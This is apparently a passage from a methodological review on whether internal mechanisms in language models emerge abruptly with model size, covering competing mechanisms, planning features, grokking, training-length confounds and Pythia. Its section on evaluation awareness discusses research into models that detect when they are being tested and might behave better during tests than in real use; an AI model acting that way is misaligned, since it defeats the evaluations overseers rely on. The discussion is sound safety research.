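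As a stricter control for their claim that the circuits do not differ, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on the first token. In six of them, a separate test confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model. The usual search then found circuits with little overlap, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This shows that the method can detect a real difference, at least in small artificial models. The researchers also calculated that their main test could reliably detect accuracy differences only above 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

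Dictionaries for different models should have equal reconstruction quality, which usually means giving them different numbers of features. In the series from Leask and colleagues, halving the error took about 32 times as many features. The error also has to account for the overall size of the activations, which varies between models. Gao and colleagues divide the error by the error of always predicting the average activation. They warn against another common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Their GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on that measure even though using its reconstructions considerably worsened the model's performance. Dictionaries with equal average error may still differ on rare features, so researchers should also compare the error on text where they expect the feature to be active.

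Each model needs a baseline of randomly chosen parts, since the damage from removing ten heads depends on how many heads the model has and how much each contributes. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared every circuit with 100 random sets containing the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. Dictionaries need a further control because even those trained on transformers with random weights can produce features that seem to have a clear meaning, as Gerasimov and colleagues point out. A plausible feature in the large model is therefore weak evidence that it has gained a new mechanism.

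Researchers should run the same causal intervention at every size, including sizes where the search found nothing. Removing one part at a time can miss a mechanism if other parts compensate, so they should also remove groups of parts and try restoring the mechanism in a damaged run. If none of these interventions has an effect in the small model, and the positive control works there, any effect of the mechanism in that training run is probably too small for the test to detect.

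## Gradual mechanisms behind sudden behaviour, and the reverse

Researchers sometimes find a working mechanism in a model that still gives the wrong answer. This can happen because a model selects its output from competing candidates. A mechanism that favours one candidate can grow for a long time before it outweighs whatever favours the rival and changes the answer.

### A two-option example

Suppose a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with either "a" or "an". The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and with two options only the difference between the logits matters. Let b be the head start that "a" has because it is the more common article, and let s be the signal from a mechanism that represents the coming word "accountant". Then

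P("an") = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − b))).

In the table below, b is 4.5 at every size, and s starts at 0 and grows by 1 each time the model doubles in size. The last column shows the more probable word.

| Parameters | Signal s | Probability of "an" | Chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0 | 1% | a |
| 1B | 1 | 3% | a |
| 2B | 2 | 8% | a |
| 4B | 3 | 18% | a |
| 8B | 4 | 38% | a |
| 16B | 5 | 62% | an |
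| 32B | 6 | 82% | an |

The signal grows in equal steps, and the probability has a transition width of about 1.3 orders of magnitude. The chosen word changes once, between 8 and 16 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the mechanism already has two thirds of the strength it has at 32 billion, but the model gives the same answer as one without the mechanism. Part of this is due to the all-or-nothing score described earlier, but the chosen word is also what a user sees.

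The threshold depends on the rival as much as on the mechanism. If b were 2.5 instead of 4.5, the answer would change at just under 3 billion parameters instead of about 11 billion, even though the mechanism at each size would be unchanged.

The steepness of an accuracy curve also depends on the test questions. Suppose b is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 4.5. Accuracy then rises from 10% to 90% over 0.77 orders of magnitude if the standard deviation is 1, but over 0.15 if it is 0.2. Accuracy on a set of very similar questions can therefore jump sharply even when the signal grows steadily.

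### A mechanism that loses most of the time

Real models contain competing mechanisms like these. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the smallest GPT-2 model on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". One mechanism recalls the fact (Apple) and another copies the false answer from the prompt (Google). The model could recall the fact for each of the 10,000 prompts used, because it gave the true answer when the false statement was left out.

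With the false statement present, the model preferred the false answer in 96% of cases, but the logits of both answers rose through the layers, from below 1 to around 15. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the model knew almost none of the facts. Ortu and colleagues could also strengthen the factual mechanism substantially by increasing a few attention values. They found that this mechanism worked mostly by suppressing the copied word, so a mechanism can compete without raising the score of its own answer.

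*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention heads were much less specialised. The competition may well exist there too, but researchers can't assume that a few heads determine the outcome in every model.

### Planning a word before its article

The two-option example resembles a real experiment on model size, in which Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They define planning by two causal conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the planned word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation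 of Austin at the word "Texas" might cause the model to produce "Austin" later, but this is only forward planning because the model would produce "is" whatever the capital was.

Their main task used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, each preceded by a solved example. The right article was "an" for 105 of them. All models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", meaning they chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models never chose "an". Recall for "an" rose smoothly through the middle sizes and exceeded 0.8 only at 14 billion parameters.

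When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the smaller models generally named the intended noun more than 60% of the time, so they did not fail simply because they couldn't find the noun. In a second task, the models had to write "is" or "are" before the number of animals left in a group. Small models calculated the number correctly but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans using transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP's output. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and either promoted the planned noun or responded to texts containing it. On questions that required "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had very few active planning features. The models with 4 and 8 billion had many when they answered correctly and far fewer when they didn't. The largest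 model had many in both cases.

They then set a model's planning features to zero in cases it had answered correctly, and the probability of "an" fell. In cases it had answered wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability rose sharply. Both interventions worked at 4 and 8 billion parameters, though boosting had a slightly larger effect in larger models. Neither had much effect when the right article was "a". This fits the two-option example, in which "a" is the default and only "an" needs support from a plan.

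Several controls make this more convincing:

- Boosting the same number of randomly chosen active features did not help, and switching off random features only occasionally did harm.
- A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as it helped, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features such as those that promote "an".
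- A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the interventions also worked.

The two interventions are not equally strong evidence. Multiplying a feature by five takes it outside its normal range, so the result shows what the feature can do, but not necessarily what it normally does. Setting it to zero tests its normal role, but only on questions the model got right. The two smallest models got no "an" questions right, so this test provides no evidence about them.

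The evidence for a gradual mechanism is therefore good between 4 and 14 billion parameters and thin below that. Even the behaviour is less sudden than "emerges at 14 billion" suggests, since recall climbs from zero at 1.7 billion to above 0.8 at 14 billion, about an eightfold increase in size. The other task has a different threshold, with recall of "is" rising from just below chance at 4 billion parameters to perfect at 8 billion. A general planning ability that switched on at one size would give both tasks the same threshold, so the difference is better explained by separate competitions with different rivals.

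Only five model sizes have transcoders, all from one family, and each model comes from a single training run. Each model has its own transcoders, all with 163,840 features per layer. As the previous section explained, transcoders with a fixed number of features tend to describe a larger model less completely. Their fixed size is therefore a less likely explanation for the lack of planning features in the smallest models, though the transcoders could differ in quality for other reasons. In a Spanish version of the task ("el" or "la"), recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, few planning features were active, and the interventions had little effect at any size.

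### Did Qwen distil the smaller models?

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the small models in a model family are students, comparing them may show how well each size copies plan-like behaviour rather than what each size would learn without a teacher.

According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers did distil all five of these models during post-training, the stage after pre-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. The students first trained on a teacher's answers. They then generated their own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model, which Hanna and Ameisen included only in tests of behaviour, went through a longer process without a teacher.

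Distillation can't explain the whole trend. All five models were distilled, but the trend in "an" also appears in the base models, which had only pre-training. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, the base models were slightly better at "an" than the distilled ones. On the other task, only the post-trained models eventually reached high recall of "is", so that threshold depends on post-training as well as size, and perhaps on how well each student model copied its teacher's grammar. Hanna and Ameisen compared the base models only by their answers, so the causal evidence for planning features comes entirely from distilled models.

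The models also differ in design. The three smallest use the same vectors for input and output tokens, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models use separate ones. The jump in recall of "is" occurs between these two groups.

### Rhyming couplets

Rhyming requires planning further ahead than choosing an article does. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets and asked for the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% when only the vowels had to match. Its circuit acted mostly late in the second line, when features that mark the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the end of the first line and brought the rhyming sound forward.

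The researchers tested forward planning by intervening at the end of the first line, where they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, they removed the last word of each altered line and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach. They did not, since a model steered towards the new rhyme produced it about as often after its original words as after the altered ones.

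Some features showed signs of shorter plans, promoting a specific word such as "night" before the model had written "in the". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often adapted the words before the promoted one. But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and had suitably adapted wording.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion about size. They tested 23 models from four families, including Qwen-3, and reported implicit planning in rhymes from 1 billion parameters upward. They computed one vector from the average difference between two rhyme families and added it at the end of the first line. The model then generally produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, they took a second line the model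 had written, deleted its last word and hid the first line. The model still completed the line with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

Maar and colleagues required a result above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen required the altered words to work better than the original ones. A weak effect can meet the first standard but not the second. Hanna and Ameisen also acknowledge that their rule for finding rhyme features misses a fair number of them, so they may have replaced only part of the plan. Anyone who claims that planning begins at 1 billion parameters, or that it barely exists at 14 billion, needs to specify the test used.

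In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a case where information about a coming rhyme grows gradually with model size, but its causal role does not. They trained probes to predict a couplet's rhyme from the model's activations at the line break. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the probe's advantage over a probe one token later rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage.

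Then they replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. Every other model, including a Llama with 70 billion, kept relying on the last word of the first line. Inferring the causal role from the probe results would therefore have given the wrong answer for almost every model. The Gemma result comes from five pairs of prompts in one model, so it is weak evidence for a size threshold, but the Llama result shows that size alone doesn't produce this mechanism.

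Ma and Rui also replaced the outputs of several attention heads at once in the large Gemma model. Replacing the one, two or three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyming word had almost no effect, while replacing five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. Competition would produce this result if the first three heads were too weak to change the rhyme, but the fourth and fifth heads may simply matter more.

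### Progress before the test scores moved

Looking for gradual progress behind a jump became well known through research on grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but only much later begins, quite suddenly, to solve new ones. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all possible pairs to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7.

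They worked out the algorithm in the finished network. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. For inputs a and b, the score of a possible answer c is a weighted sum of terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

for five values of k, called the key frequencies. Each term is largest when c is the right answer. For wrong answers, the waves mostly cancel out.

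This gave them two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the network's error when its output is limited to the components at the key frequencies. It falls as the general algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those components are removed, and it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

Training had three phases. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the third phase, when weight decay removed the memorised solution. The general algorithm was largely in place before that drop.

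This result is still about training time in a tiny network, not model size. The measures also require knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come. A later section discusses whether such internal signs can serve as forecasts.

### Right answers first, mechanism later

In Li and Webb's experiments on ABA and ABB patterns, by contrast, some models answered correctly long before they used the abstract rule. Li and Webb used the intervention described in the opening section, swapping the average activations for the two rules in every layer at the third token of the worked example. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of test prompts on which the altered model gives the answer that the opposite rule requires.

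Li and Webb compared a model of 85.9 million parameters with one of 0.53 million, using a vocabulary of only 50 tokens. The larger model reached 95% accuracy much sooner, but its flip rate was 0% at that point and rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. When the smaller model reached 95% accuracy, its flip rate was already 96%.

Li and Webb's explanation is that the larger model had enough capacity for a solution based on simple token statistics, and the tiny one did not. If a researcher had stopped training each model as soon as it was accurate, the abstract mechanism would have seemed to disappear as models grew. With more training, both models would have had it.

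The comparison covers two models that differ in depth as well as width, on one artificial task. The delay also depends on the data, since with 500 or more tokens the larger model's accuracy and flip rate rose together. The flip rate measures only answers, so a representation of the rule could grow slowly inside the larger model without changing any answers until it outweighed the statistical solution. The 6.5-fold delay therefore marks when the rule starts to control the answer, and the rule may have begun to form earlier.

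### What a jump in behaviour allows one to infer

A jump in behaviour shows that some process producing the right answer now influences the output more than competing processes do. To learn more, researchers have to apply the same causal intervention to a model on each side of the jump. The table below lists the main possibilities, assuming the test could have detected the mechanism in both models.

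| Before the jump | After the jump | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism found | Mechanism found | It formed earlier. The jump shows where it began to win. |
| Not found | Mechanism found | It became detectable somewhere between the two models, abruptly or not. |
| Not found | Not found | Another route produced the right answers. The mechanism may come later or never. |

The planning features at 4 and 8 billion parameters belong in the first row. The grokking network also belongs there, with training time in place of model size. Li and Webb's tiny model fits the second row, and their larger one fits the third. Accuracy curves alone could not have distinguished these cases.

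In the first case, the mechanism may have grown or its rival may have weakened, and a forecaster needs to know which. Measuring the support for each answer separately can help distinguish these possibilities. It also shows how close a failing model is to changing its answer. In the two-option example, the 8-billion-parameter model would switch to "an" with only slightly more than half a unit of extra support, which a different prompt or a little more training might provide.

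## Differences in training data, length and recipe

A model that fails a task may need only a little more training, but researchers usually compare finished models and attribute the difference to size. This inference is valid only if the models differ in nothing else. Developers often train larger models on more text, use a different number format or apply more elaborate post-training, and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) usually differs across families. When such a variable changes along with size, it confounds the comparison, because either could have caused a jump. The contrast between GPT-J and the fairseq models of nearly the same size was an example.

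### How training length becomes a size threshold

Suppose a mechanism forms after 2.5 billion training tokens in every model, whatever its size. This is a realistic figure, since Tigges and colleagues found induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models. Suppose also that a developer trains each model on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. A model with N parameters then sees 20N tokens, and it has the mechanism only if

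20N ≥ 2.5 billion, which means N ≥ 125 million.

If a mechanism forms after 2.5 billion training tokens regardless of model size, models trained on 20 tokens per parameter will appear to need 125 million parameters to develop it. At 100 tokens per parameter, the apparent threshold would be 25 million.

| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Mechanism | Tokens at 100 per parameter | Mechanism |
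|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.28B | absent | 1.4B | absent |
| 70M | 1.4B | absent | 7B | present |
| 160M | 3.2B | present | 16B | present |
| 410M | 8.2B | present | 41B | present |

More training runs would not expose the mistake, because every run would give the same result. Adding model sizes would only locate the false threshold more precisely. The false threshold can also be very steep. Tokens rise in proportion to parameters in this series, so a sudden change during training appears as an equally sudden change across sizes. If the mechanism grows from 10% to 90% of its final strength between 2.0 and 3.2 billion tokens, the change spans 0.2 orders of magnitude in both tokens and model size. Training the 70-million-parameter model on another 2 billion tokens would show whether it lacks the mechanism because of its size or because it was trained on too few tokens.

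Giving every model the same number of tokens removes this problem but can create the opposite one. All Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 107 tokens per parameter for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, 43 for the 6.9-billion model and 25 for the 12-billion model. A mechanism that needed 50 tokens per parameter would be present in the 2.8-billion model and missing from the two larger ones.

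Models of about the same size can also differ greatly in how a mechanism develops. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with roughly 1 billion parameters in use per token through training. Among other things, Xu counted attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. In Pythia 1B, sinks made up 11% of heads at 6 billion tokens, 30% at 21 billion and 58% at 300 billion. OLMo 1B, an open model from another group, had no sinks at 52 billion tokens, 7% at 117 billion and 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint examined.

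At about 50 billion tokens, one model has many sinks and the other has none, though they are about the same size. Xu treats this pair as a test of the training text, but the models also differ in design (OLMo has twice as many heads per layer), so the cause of the difference remains unclear.

### Evaluation awareness and a power law

The clearest dispute over differences between model families concerns evaluation awareness, an internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use. This signal matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the signal grows with model size as a power law, and proposed using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

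They built a probe for each layer from 203 pairs of test-like and deployment-like prompts. The probe is the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on the other. They then scored 400 prompts from a separate benchmark by how far the activations pointed in that direction. To measure how well the scores separated the two kinds, they used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s₁ is the score of a random prompt of one kind and s₂ that of a random prompt of the other,

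AUROC = P(s₁ > s₂) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₂).

An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores carry no information about the kind of prompt. An AUROC of 1 means that every prompt of the first kind scores above every prompt of the second, and 0 means the reverse. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, so 0.3 and 0.7 both count as a distance of 0.2. This is reasonable for testing whether any information is present, but a direction that ranks the prompts the wrong way round on a new benchmark may not represent "this is a test".

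The abstract mentions 15 models from four families, but the paper lists only ten from those families (five Gemma-3, two Phi-3, two Llama-3.1 and one GPT-OSS). The figure of 15 probably includes the Qwen models, which Chaudhary and colleagues tested but left out of the main analysis. So the power law seems to rest on ten points, and only Gemma-3 has more than two sizes. The paper gives neither an exponent nor a measure of fit.

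They excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous and because earlier work had suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Contamination would be a good reason, but the earlier evidence concerned other benchmarks. The appendix reports that the Qwen models did not show the expected increase with size, so excluding them greatly weakens the claim that the trend holds across families.

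The chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply) and the choice of layer could also affect the curve. GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default template than with two alternatives, and model families use different templates. Taking the best layer of each model slightly favours deeper models, as explained earlier.

Even a well-fitted power law would stop holding at some model size, because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.1 at 1 billion parameters and 0.2 at 10 billion, the law would give 0.4 at 100 billion and an impossible 0.8 at 1 trillion. A forecast for larger models depends on where the curve bends, and the ten points can't show that.

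### More sizes within each family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models with the same two data sets and a very similar probe. The table gives the highest AUROC in each model and the relative depth of the layer where it occurred, from 0 at the input to 1 at the last layer. The final column gives the share of prompts that the model classified correctly when asked directly whether each came from a test or from real use, where guessing would give 0.5.

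| Model | Parameters | Highest AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
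| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

The values don't rise steadily with model size in either Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2. With 200 prompts of each kind, each value has a standard error of about 0.025. The fall from 0.792 to 0.690 in Qwen is about three standard errors of the difference, and the fall from 0.756 to 0.586 in Gemma is more than four, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain either. The difference between Qwen's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models is well within the error.

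The Qwen results also show that two sizes establish little about how AUROC changes with model size. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six models, the larger model has the higher AUROC in seven and the smaller one does in eight. Chaudhary and colleagues had only two sizes each for Phi-3 and Llama-3.1.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. When given the first 60% of a question, no model produced a continuation that overlapped much with the original, and Qwen came no closer than the others. All 11 models predicted the benchmark questions less well than comparable questions. These results don't rule out looser familiarity with texts about AI testing, but they leave little reason to exclude Qwen.

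Manek's results refute a universal power law, but not an upward trend in the families that Chaudhary and colleagues used, because the two studies share only Qwen 2.5, where neither found a steady increase. The studies used different generations of Gemma (2 and 3) and Llama (3.1 and 3.2), which were trained with different recipes.

The scores may differ as well. Manek defines the peak as the highest AUROC, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 would not count. Chaudhary and colleagues score a layer by how far its AUROC is from 0.5, so AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 would both score 0.3. A strong reversed signal in Gemma 2 27B could therefore be missing from the table. Both studies measured one training run per size, and neither changed the signal inside a model to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

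There is also reason to doubt that the probe measures awareness of being tested. Manek built the direction by subtracting deployment activations from evaluation activations, but treated deployment as the class that should score higher. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore means that deployment prompts usually scored higher on a direction meant to mark evaluation. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the probe comes from a single answer token and the scores are averages over all tokens. The strength of the signal is also a poor guide to behaviour. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the highest AUROC and accuracy when asked to classify prompts is about −0.1. Llama 3.2 1B has the strongest signal but classifies prompts at about chance level, counting only the 60% of its answers that were usable.

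### A best layer that jumps

The most abrupt change in Manek's table is in the depth of the best layer, which falls from 0.56 in Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model to 0.02 in the 14-billion one. Two smooth trends could produce this change, even though it looks like a reorganisation inside the model. The numbers below are invented.

| Parameters | AUROC at depth 0.02 | AUROC at depth 0.56 | Best depth |
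|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 8B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 16B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 32B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Each peak changes by only 0.02 or 0.03 per step, but the best depth jumps when one peak overtakes the other. The real results are compatible with this. No layer exceeds 0.690 at 7 billion parameters, so the early layer that reaches 0.754 at 14 billion must have gained at least 0.064. That gain is less than two standard errors and doesn't require a sudden change. The AUROC of every layer at every size would show whether an early peak was already growing at smaller sizes. Manek notes that no model between 7 and 14 billion parameters was tested, but testing one would help less than these full curves, because the best layer has to jump at some size even if both peaks change smoothly.

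Manek suggests that larger models may represent the test context more abstractly, making it available from earlier layers. But the peak is so early that the best probe in the larger Qwen models may simply be picking up differences in vocabulary between the two kinds of prompt. A relative depth of 0.021 corresponds to the first of 48 layers, and Manek read the activations before each layer's attention step. At that point the text has passed through either one layer or none, depending on how the layers are numbered. A probe there can detect which words a prompt contains, but very little about what they mean together. A control that classifies the prompts by word counts alone would test this explanation.

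### Introspection depends on post-training

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added an activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" to Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect an injected thought when nothing was injected.

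Lindsey's results can't support a threshold in parameters, because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of the nine models. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable, did best, which could suggest that introspection appears at a certain scale, but performance did not closely follow capability among the other seven. Lindsey also tested variants that share the same pre-trained model but had post-training meant to minimise refusals. Some of these often reported injected thoughts when there were none, while others did better than the standard version. Without any post-training, none of the pre-trained models could tell whether a thought had been injected.

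*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of size more directly. It uses OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, all with the same number of parameters. The researchers subtracted the detection rate without an injection from the rate with one. The difference was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and +9.8 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

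They then trained the fine-tuned checkpoint themselves on 5,000 pairs of answers. DPO gave a difference of +14.4 points, and imitating only the better answer of each pair gave −13.5. The contrast between good and bad answers therefore mattered more than the good answers themselves. They also traced a circuit for detecting injections in Google's Gemma3-27B and found that it was absent before post-training. If a developer used DPO only for the larger models in a family, this circuit would seem to appear at a certain size.

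A model can also have the ability without showing it. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement by changing only the prompt. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. A study comparing model sizes with the default prompt would have recorded this model as lacking the ability.

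Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, compared sizes directly. They first showed that the usual yes-or-no question about injected thoughts fails in a small model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Injecting a concept made "yes" more likely by the same amount when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey had found no such bias in Opus 4.1, so the same question measures different things in the two models. Hahami and colleagues instead injected a concept into one of several sentences and asked which one it was.

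With five sentences, where guessing gives 20%, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters reached accuracies of at most 20%, about 65% and about 88%. Hahami and colleagues conclude that introspection emerges at 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally increases with size, though not strictly. How abrupt the change looks depends on how the results are summarised. The table shows their results with ten sentences, where guessing gives 10%. "Best" is the accuracy at the most favourable layer and injection strength, and "average" is the mean accuracy over all tested combinations of the two. The last column gives the average after they trained each model on the task.

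| Llama model | Best, untrained | Average, untrained | Average, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15.4% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3B | 100% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8B | 100% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The best result jumps between 1 and 3 billion parameters, while the average rises slightly. Training reverses the order, and the smallest model then has the highest average. This shows that a 1-billion-parameter model can do the task, so its failure before training wasn't due to a limit set by size. It doesn't show that the model could introspect all along, since the training may have taught it something new.

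The models in this comparison differ in more than size. Hahami and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter model under Llama 3.2 but elsewhere call it Llama 3.1, an earlier release. Their largest Gemma model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion per token, as many as the next smaller Gemma model. Whether it counts as much larger depends on whether size means total parameters or parameters used per token.

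### Which axis answers which question

Researchers can plot the same results against parameters, compute, tokens or loss, and a threshold that appears on one axis may not appear on another. The right axis depends on what they want to know.

| Question | Axis | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Do more parameters produce the mechanism? | Parameters | Training tokens, data and recipe |
| What will a larger training budget produce? | Compute | The rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens |
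| When during training does the mechanism form? | Tokens | Model size, data and recipe |
| Does it come with better prediction, however achieved? | Pre-training loss | Tokenizer and test text |

A developer who always trains on 20 tokens per parameter could use the false threshold of 125 million parameters for forecasts, because their next models would be trained at the same ratio. The forecasts would fail once the developer changed the ratio.

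Compute doesn't solve the problem, because larger models need more of it to process the same number of tokens. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 125-million-parameter model reaches 2.5 billion tokens after about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a 1-billion-parameter model needs eight times as many to reach the same count. Of the four axes, only tokens would put this mechanism's threshold at the same value for every model size. Plotting full training runs of several sizes against each axis is therefore a useful check. If the curves for different sizes coincide on one axis, as those of Du and colleagues roughly did for loss, size probably matters only through that variable. If they don't coincide on any axis, size may have an effect of its own.

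Per-token loss is a poor axis for comparing model families with different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer splits a text into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,200. A model with a loss of 2.4 using the first tokenizer and a model with a loss of 2.0 using the second give the whole text the same probability, since both total losses are 2,400 nats. But a threshold at 2.2 would separate the two models. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens avoids this.

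### Pythia as a matched series

Separating the effect of size from the effects of training data, length and recipe requires a series of models in which developers kept everything but size the same. The most widely used is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed for this purpose. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text in the same order, in batches of about 2 million tokens, and each has 154 public checkpoints. A second copy of the suite was trained on the same text with near-duplicates removed.

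Researchers can use the checkpoints to study model size and training tokens together. Biderman and colleagues measured how much better models multiply numbers that are common in the training text than rare ones. The table gives this gap in percentage points, for prompts with four worked examples.

| Tokens seen | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 82B | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
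| 300B | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

After 27 billion tokens, the gap rises gently with size. After 300 billion, it rises sharply between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. A researcher would therefore see a size threshold in the finished models but not in the early checkpoints. Compute alone can't explain the sharp rise, because after 82 billion tokens the 2.8-billion-parameter model had used less compute than the finished 1-billion model, yet its gap was already more than twice as large as that model's final gap. This result concerns behaviour, but the same comparison would work for a mechanism.

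The step could still have a cause other than the number of parameters, because the Pythia models also differ in other ways. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, while the 410-million model has 24 and the 2.8-billion model has 32. A mechanism that needs depth could appear at 410 million parameters, vanish at 1 billion and return at 1.4 billion, where the model again has 24 layers. The highest learning rate also falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the two largest. This difference is hard to avoid because larger models usually need lower rates.

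The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model also differs in its number format. According to Pythia's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the developers trained it in bf16 and every other model in fp16, because its loss spiked late in training with fp16 and they could not fix the problem. In quantization experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, the choice between bf16 and fp16 changed how much performance a model lost from rounding. Researchers studying extreme activations in Pythia should therefore check whether their conclusions change without the 1-billion-parameter model.

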